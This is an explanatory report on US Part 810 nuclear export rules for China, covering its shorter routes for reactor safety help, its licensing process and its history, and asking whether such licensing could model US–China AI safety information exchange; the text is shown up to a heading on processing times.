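# US licensing of nuclear safety cooperation with China as a precedent for AI safety exchange

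## What do US nuclear export rules control, and what is the comparison with AI?

The United States regulates exports of civil nuclear technology under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and its rules for China are among the strictest. A US company can send ordinary reactor technology to Japan, South Korea or France without prior approval, but the Secretary of Energy must decide case by case whether it can send the same technology to China (Strangis, 2021, *Overview of 10 CFR Part 810 Program*, for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the scheme). In 2018 the US government tightened the terms further because it was concerned that China was seeking advanced technology outside the legal channels.

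The rules are less strict for help with reactor safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* provides a shorter route to authorization for advice on running an existing foreign reactor safely, and an even shorter one for radiological emergencies. Under the 2018 policy, officials start with a presumption of approval when a Chinese company requests new operational safety technology, such as a way to run its existing reactor with less risk of an accident, subject to checks on the technology and on who receives it. They presume denial for other new technology, including new reactor designs.

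Whether an arrangement like this could work for artificial intelligence depends on what exactly the nuclear rules control. They start from a physical substance.

### Why civil nuclear knowledge is dual-use

Technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military uses. Nuclear power is the standard example, because power reactors produce plutonium in normal operation. The Congressional Research Service's 2015 report *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* explained how a government could use this plutonium for weapons. Plutonium from ordinary spent fuel contains isotopes that weapon designers prefer to avoid, but experts widely accept that it could be used in a bomb. Refueling more often than usual produces plutonium better suited to weapons.

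The same report described it as improbable that China would do this. China already had an estimated 1.8 metric tons of military plutonium, and no country has ever used light water reactors, the type US firms sell, to make plutonium for weapons. Another of its reasons, the Pentagon's expectation at the time that China would keep its nuclear force limited, is now weaker.

In 2007 the US firm Westinghouse agreed to supply China with its most advanced reactor, the AP1000, whose emergency cooling relies on gravity, natural circulation and evaporation. Westinghouse's own risk assessment put the chance of core damage at 1% of the level at existing plants. The AP1000 also has unusual sealed pumps, which critics feared would help China's naval reactor program and so its submarines. The pumps were part of the design, so no one could sell the safer reactor without also offering some buyers a possible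 military gain.

US law controls activities that contribute to making special nuclear material, rather than dual-use nuclear knowledge in general. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026) follows the statute in defining this material as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and anything else the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides to add. Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act makes it unlawful for any person to take part, "directly or indirectly", in producing such material outside the United States without permission. Power reactors make plutonium as they run, so advice on running one can count as indirect participation. The Department of Energy therefore applies the rule to commercial power plants and research reactors as well as to parts of the fuel cycle.

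The other basic tool is safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. In most countries safeguards cover all nuclear material. China, one of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons, has looser terms. Under an agreement in force since 1989, the IAEA may inspect only the facilities that China chooses to list. Inspecting a listed Chinese power station gives good evidence about that station but almost none about the military program. Safeguards also affect safety help, because the shorter route for operational safety advice is open only to safeguarded reactors.

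### Which agency controls what

Three US agencies regulate nuclear exports. NNSA's *Nuclear Nexus*, a guide to export compliance, divides their authority by type of export.

| Agency | What it controls | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, through NNSA | Technology and assistance to foreign nuclear activities | 10 CFR Part 810 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nuclear equipment and materials | 10 CFR Part 110 |
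| Commerce Department | Nuclear-related dual-use items | Export Administration Regulations (EAR) |

Part 810 is the most relevant rule here because it controls the transfer of knowledge. It covers reactor design information, consulting, training and certain software, whether the knowledge is shared on paper, by email or in person. It can apply even inside the United States. If a Chinese national learns controlled technology at an American plant, the law treats this as an export (a "deemed export"). The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the rule that gave Part 810 most of its present form, exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research.

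Part 810 has two forms of permission. A general authorization is written into the regulation itself, though some, including those for safety help, still require notice to the Department of Energy or its written approval. A specific authorization is a licence that the Secretary of Energy grants for a particular transfer after finding that it "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must concur in that finding, and the Secretary must also consult the NRC and the Departments of Commerce and Defense. For China and Russia, the law adds the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

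Most Part 810 filings never reach the Secretary of Energy. According to Strangis, in fiscal year 2020 reports on generally authorized activities made up 76% of all Part 810 reports and applications, and the specific authorizations themselves made up 4%. Part 810 is permissive for most destinations but demanding for a few, and the 2015 rule kept China in the second group.

A large project can need permission from all three agencies, and a refusal by any one can stall it. In June 2025, during a trade war with China, the Commerce Department suspended licences for parts and equipment that US suppliers sell to Chinese nuclear plants, according to four people cited in Reuters' *US suspends licenses to ship nuclear plant parts to China, sources say* (2025). Part 810 does not prevent such a suspension, so a Chinese operator could in principle lawfully receive American advice on a faulty valve but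 not a replacement valve.

### The 123 agreement with China

In addition to these licensing rules, Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a treaty-like agreement between governments, which Congress reviews, before the United States can export reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel.

The two governments signed the first such agreement with China in July 1985, but almost 13 years passed before any export could take place under it. Congress approved the agreement but barred licences until the President had certified that China would use what it received for peaceful purposes and had reported on China's nonproliferation policies. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation. President Clinton signed the necessary certifications in January 1998, ahead of a summit, and the congressional review ended that March. The current agreement was signed in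 April 2015, took effect that October and runs until 2045, though either side can end it with a year's notice.

The US civil nuclear agreement with China provides the legal basis for exporting reactors, components and fuel. It also gives China advance consent to enrich US-supplied uranium to just under 20% uranium-235 and to reprocess spent fuel of US origin, at sites that are under IAEA safeguards or eligible for them. It excludes restricted data, the statutory category of nuclear information that the government has not declassified, and "sensitive nuclear technology", which is chiefly know-how for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production. The agreement does not commit anyone to sell anything, and each export still needs its own licence. In the hearing printed as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Civil Nuclear Agreement with China* (2018), Thomas Countryman, then an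 Assistant Secretary of State, called it a framework for export decisions.

Part 810 is partly separate from this structure. Kerr and Nikitin point out that neither a Part 810 authorization nor a Commerce licence for dual-use items legally requires a 123 agreement. Having an agreement counts in an applicant's favour but does not replace authorization. China has had a working agreement since 1998 and still needs specific authorizations. If the 2015 agreement ended, reactor sales would lose their legal basis, but American safety advice to a Chinese plant could still be legally authorized, though it might not be politically possible.

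### Safety, security and technology transfer

People often use "nuclear cooperation with China" to cover three activities with different purposes.

Reactor safety means preventing accidents. A typical form of safety assistance is a probabilistic risk assessment, which identifies the ways a plant could fail and estimates how likely each is. The 2015 rule gives this as an example of operational safety assistance.

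Nuclear security covers the guards, locks, detectors and accounting that stop people, including those with staff passes, from stealing nuclear material or sabotaging a site. A reactor can be secure without being safe from accidents such as a meltdown, and vice versa.

Commercial technology transfer means selling the ability to build and operate nuclear plants. The main Chinese example is the AP1000 deal, in which Westinghouse sold four reactors for an announced $8 billion and agreed to hand over the technology so that Chinese firms could eventually build their own. China later developed a larger version with exports in mind.

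The categories overlap, and the people involved have had reasons to blur them. The US industry's trade association defended reactor sales to China partly on safety grounds, since the exports let China deploy safer designs. That argument has some merit, but it would justify selling almost any modern reactor to almost anyone. If a rule favoured "safety" without defining it, sellers would soon present their exports as safety help. Part 810 partly avoids this problem by limiting its shorter route for foreign reactors to those that already exist, and by requiring the applicant to cite the safety standards that the help will address.

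The 123 agreement does little to distinguish the three. Its text (*Treaties and Other International Acts Series 15-1029*) lists "a higher level of safety" among the two countries' common goals, but that is in the preamble. At the 2015 hearing, Senator Benjamin Cardin complained that nothing in the agreement directly addressed the prospect of another Fukushima or Chernobyl in China. Countryman replied, in effect, that the agreement makes it easier to cooperate on safety and security by other means. Both can be right. The agreement is mostly about trade and nonproliferation, so a model of safety cooperation has to come from the licensing rules and the two governments' joint projects.

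### The comparison with AI

The United States restricts Chinese access to advanced AI chips, but it also benefits if Chinese AI systems are safe, since a serious accident might affect other countries. AI safety information, meaning knowledge intended to prevent harm from AI systems, includes incident reports, test methods, safeguards and training techniques. The question is whether the US government could license this information to Chinese parties, on conditions set in advance, while still restricting AI capabilities, much as Part 810 makes it easier to provide reactor safety help while restricting the transfer of new reactor designs. This assumes that sharing AI safety information requires a licence, which is a separate question of current export law.

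The nuclear rules are tied to a physical substance, special nuclear material. An official can ask whether a transfer helps to produce it, and an inspector can weigh it. AI capability has no equivalent substance, so a similar rule for AI would need some other test of what counts as help.

Nobody appears to have proposed Part 810 itself as a model for AI safety exchange. Published comparisons with nuclear cooperation mostly concern weapons security. The closest is RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which does not mention Part 810 but starts from permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, reasoning that a safer rival would make America safer. In RAND's account, a lack of earlier contact between experts got in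 the way of similar cooperation with China. RAND favors something similar with China on AI but is concerned that many safety techniques also make models more capable, and it suggests that it may be safer to stick to subjects such as incident reporting and risk management.

Ding's article *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which studies when states share nuclear safety and security technologies with their rivals, raises a concern similar to RAND's about expert contact. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, Ding's cases include the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China, and he finds that complex technologies are harder to share because the two sides have to work closely together, which risks exposing each side's secrets. The same problem could arise in AI, where the most valuable safety techniques may be the most complex.

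Bucknall et al. (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, and Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, both discuss how rivals could cooperate on AI safety, but neither draws on nuclear export law. Sheehan, writing after the US and Chinese governments had agreed to open an official dialogue on AI, argues for sharing techniques that add much more to safety than to capability. His example is a method that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which he thinks the United States would want even its adversaries to adopt. A licensing officer would have to make a similar judgment, but Sheehan does not propose a licence.

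Sharing permissive action links was one government's decision about one family of devices, whereas Part 810 is a standing rule under which private companies ask to share many kinds of knowledge and officials have to sort the requests. The weapons cases can show that rivals sometimes help each other with safety, but they provide little evidence about how a government might manage such help routinely, which is what a licensing system would be useful for.

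A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objected more broadly to comparing AI with nuclear technology. It argued that the differences outweigh the similarities, chiefly because tens of firms in many countries develop AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit. This is a strong argument against copying the treaties that try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It applies less to Part 810, which has long operated in a market where French, Russian, South Korean and other vendors compete with American ones. The listed factors that the Energy Department considers for a specific authorization include whether the foreign buyer could get comparable technology from another source.

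## Which safety help can reach a Chinese reactor by a shorter route?

A US company that wants to help a Chinese reactor run more safely does not always need a licence from the Secretary of Energy. Some help needs no permission under Part 810, and some needs only a notice or an official's written approval. The route depends on who gives the help and which reactor receives it, as well as on the help itself. eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*, the online text of § 810.6 as of June 2026, and the Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) together give these routes, from lightest to heaviest:

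| Route | Before the work starts | If the Energy Department does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public information, fundamental research, exports that another agency authorizes | Nothing under Part 810 | No answer needed |
| State Department exchanges and IAEA work | Nothing, but a report within 30 days after starting | No answer needed |
| Radiological emergency | Written notice | Work can start after 48 hours |
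| Safety reviews at US plants | Written notice with full application data | Work cannot start |
| Operational safety help to an existing safeguarded reactor abroad | The same, plus the safety standards that the help addresses | Work cannot start |
| Everything else | Application for a specific authorization | Work cannot start |

### Help that falls outside Part 810

Anyone can send a Chinese operator safety information that is already public. The Department of Energy's *10 CFR Part 810* defines public information as information "generally accessible, without restriction, to the public". Under the 2016 guidance, that includes a talk in an open forum but excludes information that a customer can get only from the seller and cannot share without permission.

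It is less clear whether the exemption covers an expert who explains public information. The older text excluded any "technical embellishment, enhancement, explanation or interpretation" that was not public. The 2015 text dropped those words, but its definition of controlled "assistance" includes instruction, training and consulting. A US engineer can therefore email a published manual to a Chinese plant, but probably needs authorization to train the staff to apply it to their reactor.

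The results of fundamental research are also exempt from Part 810. The Department of Energy illustrates the limit of this exemption with university projects that have corporate partners. Such a project is exempt if the university may publish the results, but not if the company can first remove anything it wants to keep as a trade secret.

Applied research is harder to classify. The definition of fundamental research includes it, provided scientists would ordinarily publish the results. Yet the Department of Energy wrote in the preamble to the 2015 rule that applied research "crosses the boundary" into possible uses in particular reactors, and that it would not generally authorize such work. Freedom to publish is probably the better guide, since the regulation's definition depends on it, but a university group studying a specific Chinese reactor would be wise to ask the department first.

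Part 810 also exempts exports that the NRC, the State Department or the Commerce Department authorizes. The Department of Energy interprets the NRC exemption to cover anything the NRC sponsors or licenses, in the United States or overseas, so the US safety regulator can run its own projects with Chinese counterparts without a Part 810 authorization.

For a company, the same exemption often just means applying to a different agency. Part 810 covers the reactor vessel, the equipment that controls the reactor's power, and the parts that contain or touch the primary coolant, which carries heat away from the core. Advice on a leaking coolant pump therefore falls under Part 810. The Commerce Department regulates exports for the steam turbine and generator, including advice on a cracked turbine blade.

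Controlled reactor data does not become exempt just because the sender wants to prevent an accident. This follows from the Department's reply to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the main US industry trade association, which had asked it to exempt information that companies share for sales and marketing. The Department said it would judge a transfer by its content, not its intent.

### Exchanges, IAEA work and reviews of US plants

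Some help needs no advance approval from the Department of Energy because another public body already backs it. eCFR lists exchange programs that the State Department has approved in consultation with the Department of Energy, work by full-time IAEA employees, and other people's work for the IAEA if the State or Energy Department sponsors or approves it. Anyone using these routes must report to the Department of Energy within 30 days after starting, and must have the recipient's agreement not to pass the technology on to places outside the general authorization without the Department's consent.

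Unlike the route for companies, neither of these routes requires the reactor to be under safeguards or even finished. As the text is written, an American on the IAEA's staff could advise on the safety of a Chinese plant under construction, but a US engineering firm acting on its own would need a specific authorization to give the same advice.

The Department of Energy confirmed in 2015 that some safety work is generally authorized for countries that are not on the approved list, such as China. A strict reader could still conclude that none of the routes is open to China, because § 810.6 withdraws its general authorizations wherever "assistance described in § 810.7" is involved, and § 810.7 begins with any covered activity in an unlisted country. The Department clearly does not read the rule this way, and in practice the proviso excludes enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production and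 similar activities.

Chinese engineers can also learn about safety by reviewing American plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body, runs assessments in which outside experts compare a plant's practices with those elsewhere. A Chinese member of such a team would inevitably see some technical information. The Department reasons that the help goes to the American plant, and that what the visitor learns is incidental and poses no significant proliferation risk. It still requires written notice, full application data and its own written approval within 45 days.

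A separate general authorization covers Chinese nationals who work at US nuclear plants, which would otherwise involve a deemed export. The employee must sign a confidentiality agreement and have unescorted access to the plant under NRC rules, and the employer must report the arrangement. The checks for unescorted access include drug testing, a psychological interview and a review of past employment. The industry asked the Department to accept the lighter checks required for handling sensitive security information, which amount to a criminal records search. The Department consulted the NRC and refused.

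### Emergency help, and what silence means

If a Chinese reactor is releasing, or is about to release, enough radioactivity to endanger people beyond the site, a US company can send the Department a written notice and start work unless the Department objects within 48 hours. An accident that endangers only the plant's workers does not qualify.

There must also be no other way to meet the emergency. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to delete this condition, arguing that companies should not have to prove during a crisis that nobody else could help. The Department of Energy kept it but added the words "in DOE's assessment", so that officials make the judgment instead of the company.

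The Department of Energy used an earlier version of this authority in 2011, when Japan asked for help at Fukushima. In its 2013 proposal, the Department wrote that the system had worked as intended and let US industry respond rapidly. This is good evidence that officials can act fast, but weaker evidence about China, because US firms could already send Japan most reactor technology without a specific authorization.

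A company offering operational safety help must wait for the Department's written approval, and if 45 days pass without an answer, it still may not start. For emergency help, the regulation requires only that the Department not object, although the 2016 guidance describes approval as a requirement there too.

The 2015 rule required licences for companies already working in countries it removed from the approved list. As a transitional arrangement, the Nuclear Energy Institute suggested letting these companies treat a lack of objection as acceptance. The Department of Energy answered that a non-inimicality finding "cannot be met by DOE not meeting a deadline of any kind".

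The emergency route is consistent with that answer because the Secretary has already made the finding for emergency help as a class, and officials who stay silent leave that finding in place. But the Secretary has also made an advance finding for operational safety help, so the Department could probably have treated silence as consent there too, though it chose to check each request.

The Department of Energy created the operational safety route in 1993 to improve reactor safety worldwide, help US firms win safety-related business, and cut paperwork. In September 2011, six months after the Fukushima accident, it proposed to abolish that route and keep only the emergency one. Many commenters objected that this would shut US firms out of cooperative safety work and hand the business to foreign competitors.

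The Department of Energy relented in 2013 but was unhappy with how companies had used the route. It said they had used it "very seldom" in twenty years, and that many requests had not tied the proposed help to established safety standards. It also complained that companies had made unsupported claims that a service was safety-related in order to get a quick answer on work that deserved a full review. It gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how common this was, but the complaint shows that relabeling worried the officials who ran the scheme.

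The operational safety route is shorter because it skips the Secretary's separate decision on the case and the written assurances that the State Department would otherwise seek from the Chinese government. It saves companies little paperwork. The applicant should still supply what a full application would contain, including who owns the company, which plant will receive the help, the value and length of the work, and whether anyone expects to transfer the technology onward.

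The Department told the Nuclear Energy Institute that the Atomic Energy Act does not let the Secretary delegate that decision. A general authorization in effect gets around this by having the Secretary approve a category once, after which lower officials check whether each request belongs in it. The exact wording of the category therefore matters a great deal.

### Which Chinese reactors are safeguarded?

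The operational safety route is open only to an "existing safeguarded" civilian reactor in a country that has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA or "an equivalent voluntary offer". China meets the country requirement because its safeguards agreement is a voluntary offer.

China announced the offer in 1985 at the IAEA's annual conference. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported that the offer surprised delegates because China was the only one of the five acknowledged nuclear powers that had not submitted any civilian facility to inspection. The Chinese delegate promised to open "some of its civilian nuclear installations" to inspection but did not name them. No Chinese reactor could qualify for the shorter route without the agreement that took effect in 1989.

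Law.asia's *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards* explains that the state offers facilities and the IAEA then selects some of them. A Chinese reactor can therefore be on offer without the IAEA applying safeguards to it, including inspections.

The IAEA's annual report for 2022 listed only two selected facilities in China, a power reactor and an enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website. The IAEA's findings for 2024 likewise covered only "selected facilities" in China and the other four nuclear-weapon states.

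Part 810 does not define "safeguarded", and the 2016 guidance repeats the word without explaining it. The word could mean only reactors where the IAEA applies safeguards, which in 2022 was one of China's dozens of power reactors, or it could be read more widely, in which case any reactor that China has offered for safeguards would count.

The narrow reading fits the text better. The rule has one condition for the reactor and another for the country, and the reactor condition would add little if a country's voluntary offer satisfied both. The narrow reading also makes sense in most of the world, where safeguards cover every civil reactor. The wide reading better fits the purpose of the route, since a safety provision that covers only one Chinese power reactor can do little for Chinese safety. A company can ask the Department for advice, which normally takes up to 30 days, but only a written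 interpretation by the Department's General Counsel, or one that the Secretary authorizes in writing, is binding.

In the older text that the Department of Energy reprints, neither the operational safety route nor the emergency route required IAEA safeguards. The operational safety route covered any existing civilian nuclear power plant in the listed countries, including China. Both routes now apply only to facilities that are under safeguards or licensed by the NRC. Read strictly, this bars a US company from using the 48-hour emergency route for a meltdown at a Chinese reactor that the IAEA has not selected for safeguards. Officials seem unlikely to insist on this in a real emergency, but the text does not guarantee that they won't.

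Requiring safeguards makes sense in a rule about plutonium, but safeguards have little to do with accidents. The reactor that inspectors select may be among the safest in the country. Operational safety help for any reactor outside the category needs a specific authorization. The 2018 policy on China sets a presumption of approval for such authorizations.

### What counts as operational safety?

Part 810 defines operational safety as a reactor's ability to run in compliance with national standards or widely accepted international ones. Those standards must aim to prevent uncontrolled or inadvertent criticality (a chain reaction that the operators cannot control or did not intend), prevent or limit releases of radioactivity, limit staff exposure to radiation, or protect people off-site. The help can take almost any form, including expert advice, equipment, software, analysis and training,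 as long as it makes the reactor better able to meet the standards.

The older definition had the same aims but did not mention standards, so a company could argue that almost any improvement made an accident less likely. Since 2015 the company has had to identify the standard its work would help the operator meet, which gives officials something to check.

One weakness of this test is that a new safety technique may be ahead of every existing standard, leaving the applicant nothing to cite. The text also leaves open whose "national standards" count. They probably include the host country's, because an operator has to follow its own regulator. If so, the Chinese regulator could widen the range of eligible American help by adopting a new standard.

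The Department of Energy described the 2015 definition as broader than the old one, and in some ways it is. It explicitly covers safety reviews at US plants and refers to civilian reactors instead of only power plants. But it is narrower for a Chinese power plant, because the applicant now has to satisfy both the standards condition and the safeguards condition.

### The 2015 dispute over the definition

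US industry welcomed the decision to keep the shorter route and then tried to widen it. The Ad Hoc Utility Group, whose members operated 56 reactors, and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, sent the Department of Energy their own draft of the definition. The Department rejected the draft because it covered services "to improve design and/or efficiencies of nuclear reactors", which the Department considered to go beyond safety.

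The Department was more receptive on probabilistic risk assessments. ERIN Engineering and Research, a US consultancy, argued that these studies should fall outside Part 810 altogether. It said that the method is public and that, although each study contains details of a particular plant, nobody learns from the process or the final report how to design or operate a reactor more efficiently.

The Department wrote that it agreed, but its ruling was not quite what ERIN had asked for. It ruled that risk assessments of existing foreign plants are generally authorized as operational safety help. This places them inside Part 810, and a consultant who wants to do one in China still needs written approval. The ruling also shows the limits of the public information exemption, because applying a published method to a particular reactor was enough to bring the work under Part 810.

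ERIN's argument comes close to a general test for safety help, whether it teaches the recipient to design or run a reactor more efficiently. The test is useful, but risk assessments do not pass it as cleanly as ERIN suggested, because an operator that learns which components hardly affect the risk of an accident can also spend less on maintaining them.

The sharper disagreement was about new plants. The shorter route for foreign reactors covers only existing ones, while the route for American plants also covers proposed plants and plants under construction. The utilities and the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to merge the two routes and make eligibility depend on the recipient's nationality. The Ad Hoc Utility Group also wanted the route to cover new plants in countries like China, arguing that bringing in current safety methods and US operators' experience at the design stage was "crucial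 for the safety of nuclear plants".

Moving a backup generator above the flood line is far cheaper when a plant is being designed than after it is built. Some safety features, such as cooling that works without pumps, are almost impossible to add later. A rule that favors help to existing plants therefore favors repairing safety problems over preventing them at the design stage.

The Department replied that the difference was intentional. It said that providing information during the design and construction of a new plant, in a country that needs specific authorization, was "a much higher proliferation risk". It did not explain why, but the likely reason is that design knowledge can be reused in every later plant, while advice on running an existing reactor mostly helps that reactor.

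This reply is only partly convincing in China's case. China already had weapons and military plutonium, so the spread of power reactor designs was a smaller proliferation concern there than in a country without either. But the Department was writing one rule for every country not on the approved list, and companies could still apply to provide design-stage help through the full licensing process, where officials can consider the particular buyer and technology. The slowness of that process may discourage companies from offering some safety improvements.

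### One risk assessment in three versions

Suppose a Chinese utility asks a US consultancy to study what would happen if its reactor lost outside electricity. A reactor produces heat even after it shuts down, so the plant needs backup power for its cooling pumps. In this example, which uses invented figures, outside power fails once in 20 years, or 0.05 times per year. All the backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and the staff then fail one time in 10 to restore power before the core is damaged. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.001 and 0.1 gives a frequency of 5 in a million per year for this accident sequence. A full assessment repeats the calculation for many sequences and adds up the results.

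If the reactor is running and under IAEA safeguards, the Department's 2015 ruling covers the study. The consultancy emails a notice with the full application data and cites the safety standards the study addresses. It cannot begin the study until it has written approval. If the IAEA has not selected the reactor for safeguards, the same study probably needs a specific authorization.

Suppose the utility also wants to know how much more electricity the reactor could produce. Running at higher power leaves more heat to remove after a shutdown, so the staff have less time to restore the electricity supply. If their chance of failing rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, the frequency doubles to 10 in a million per year. The consultancy can run the same model at several power levels and tell the utility how far it can raise the power before the risk exceeds the regulator's limit.

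The Department has not ruled specifically on studies of this kind, but it refused to include efficiency improvements, which suggests that advice on raising output falls outside the shorter route. The consultancy could split the contract, sending the safety study by the shorter route and applying for a specific authorization for the rest. A split would not settle the matter if the Chinese regulator required a new risk assessment before any increase in power, because the consultancy could then cite a genuine safety standard for a study with a commercial purpose. Since the Department looks at content instead of intent, it might approve a study that only measured the risk at the higher power and gave no advice on how to reach it.

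In the third version, the plant is still being designed. The consultancy uses the same model and finds that adding a backup generator of a different type would cut the chance of losing all backup power from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The frequency of the sequence then falls to 0.5 in a million per year, and the designers add the generator at little cost. This may be the most valuable of the three studies for safety, but it does not qualify for the shorter route because the reactor does not exist yet. The consultancy would have to apply for a specific authorization, and if officials treated the study as help with a new reactor design, they would start from a presumption of denial under the 2018 policy.

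## How is a full nuclear technology licence decided, and how long does it take?

A US consultancy that wants to advise on a Chinese reactor needs a specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy unless the work qualifies for a shorter route. This requirement dates from 1956, when the first version of the rules imposed it on 15 Communist countries and regions, according to *Part 810 Reform* (Bowen, 2017), a study for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a US group that promotes new nuclear technology. Six US government bodies now take part in a decision on China. In most cases, the Chinese government must make written promises before the Secretary signs.

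### What the applicant states and what officials weigh

The application contains much the same information as a notice for operational safety help, including any foreign individual, company or government agency that owns or controls the applicant. In 2013 the Department of Energy proposed letting applicants add any information they wished about the factors the Secretary considers. It dropped this proposal in the 2015 rule and instead listed specific facts that applicants must supply.

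NNSA staff then write an analysis with help from the Department's national laboratories, nuclear energy office and lawyers. *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the factors the staff consider. These include whether the country has a 123 agreement with the United States, belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and has IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The 2015 rule added another factor, whether the country's government is in good standing on its nonproliferation commitments.

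China's record on these factors is mixed. It has a 123 agreement and is a party to the treaty, but safeguards cover only some of its civil facilities. Bowen also reports US concerns about China's nonproliferation record, its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan, intellectual property, and the possible diversion of civil technology to naval reactors.

Officials also consider whether the buyer could get comparable help elsewhere. This factor usually favors the applicant, because refusing an ordinary American service may only send the business to a foreign competitor. It favors the applicant least when a US company has a safety technique that nobody else offers, even though the Chinese operator may then have the most to gain.

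The Secretary's decision depends on one finding, that the transfer will not be inimical to the interest of the United States. The Department of Energy (2026) paraphrases "not inimical" as "not harmful, adverse, or hostile". An applicant therefore does not have to prove that a safer Chinese reactor would benefit Americans, and such a benefit does not guarantee approval if officials see a military risk.

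### Who else has a say

After NNSA finishes its analysis, it sends the application to the State Department for concurrence and to the NRC, the Commerce Department and the Defense Department for their views. Only the State Department has a formal veto, but the others can cause long delays. In one case from GAO's audit, the Defense Department attached limits on what some foreign nationals could see and where they could go. NNSA set the application aside for ten months while it asked the Defense Department to reconsider, and the department eventually dropped the limits.

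Congress added further steps for China and Russia in section 3136 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site, the Director of National Intelligence must have a chance to present the intelligence agencies' views before the Secretary decides on a transfer. The section also requires 14 days' notice to Congress before an approval, a report every 90 days and a yearly compliance assessment.

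The Director has no veto under these rules. The 14-day notice period gives members of Congress time to object before an approval becomes final, and it adds little to a process that takes months. Its political effect may be larger than the delay, since a Secretary who approves a transfer to China knows that Congress will soon hear about it.

### Written assurances from Beijing

For a transfer to a Chinese organization, the State Department requires the Chinese government to promise to use the technology only for peaceful purposes and not to pass it on without US consent.

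Both requirements come from the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting countries, including China, agree on common conditions for nuclear trade. The United States asks for more than the guidelines do. The guidelines call for the supplier's consent to onward transfers of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water technology, but not of ordinary reactor technology. US officials could therefore ask China for a weaker promise on reactor safety work, though they would then have less control over where the knowledge goes next.

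These promises are hard to verify. IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material, but they cannot learn from this whether an engineer has reused American advice at another plant.

China's assurances can be slow to arrive. In April 2009 NNSA asked other agencies to review the export of a computer program to a Chinese university for teaching and research, and requested answers within 30 days. The State Department concurred in January 2011, about two weeks after it received China's assurance. US officials told GAO that the review took 645 days because of delays in getting the assurance.

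The process was faster with the United Arab Emirates because the State Department and the UAE government agreed on standard wording in 2010, so they did not have to negotiate each assurance separately. State Department officials told GAO that they saw a need for a simpler process in China too. The 2015 agreement with China has a provision on technology exports, which other US nuclear cooperation agreements lack, but Bowen found that the two governments had not yet put it into effect in 2017.

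### Conditions, reports and penalties

The Secretary's approval letter makes the non-inimicality finding depend on conditions meant to hold the exporter, the recipient and the recipient's government responsible for protecting the technology. Approvals expire, and a company that wants to continue must apply for a renewal. It may also need an amendment even if the foreign customer has only changed its name or address.

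The company must report on the work it does under the authorization. GAO found that the Department checked compliance mainly by reading these reports, but officials analyzed fewer than 10% of them in depth and had no method for picking out the riskiest. They also gave companies no guidance on reporting their own possible violations.

The Department can revoke, suspend or modify an authorization, but by 2014 it had never taken formal action over a Part 810 violation. It could refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department, whose officials knew of no Part 810 prosecutions from 2008 to 2013. In 2016 US prosecutors indicted China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN), a state-owned reactor operator. A court can fine or imprison offenders, and the maximum sentence is life if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

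For many years the Department had no settled way to punish lesser violations. Officials were unsure whether they could impose civil fines until Congress clarified their authority in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *DOE Issues Final Rule for Civil Penalties Under 10 CFR Part 810* (2023). The Department proposed procedures for imposing fines in October 2019 and adopted them in January 2023.

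According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the Department of Energy could then fine a company $112,131 for each day of a continuing violation. A 30-day violation could cost about $3.4 million. The Department has since adjusted its fines in its *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties*.

When it announced the 2023 rule, the Department of Energy (2023) said it believed that US companies generally comply with Part 810. That may be true, but GAO's findings are a reason for caution, because a department that examines few reports closely will miss some violations.

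### Deemed exports

For a deemed export, such as disclosing reactor technology to a Chinese citizen in Ohio, the employer must apply for authorization and describe the employee and the technology. In these cases the employee makes written promises, and the State Department does not ask the Chinese government for assurances.

Part 810 exempts transfers to lawful permanent residents and to people with protected status under immigration law, such as refugees. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore work on the same documents as an American colleague. The rule does cover some staff outside the United States. An American firm that hires a Chinese national for its Paris office may need a specific authorization for the transfer, known as a "deemed re-export".

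The main exception since 2015 is the general authorization for foreign staff who meet the requirements for unescorted access to US plants. A university usually still needs the Secretary's approval for a Chinese researcher to work with controlled technology if the researcher does not meet those requirements.

The exception addressed delays in authorizing foreign employees at US nuclear plants. GAO heard of an Indian engineer who could not do the full job at one plant without a specific authorization. The approval took 14 months, and the engineer left before it came. A utilities' group argued that such delays deterred companies from hiring people who could run plants safely, so the rule could also harm safety in the United States.

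### How long each stage takes

GAO analyzed all 89 specific authorizations granted from 2008 through 2013, and Bowen reprints its figures. GAO defined the initial stage as any legal or technical analysis before the other agencies' review, and the final stage as everything after that review.

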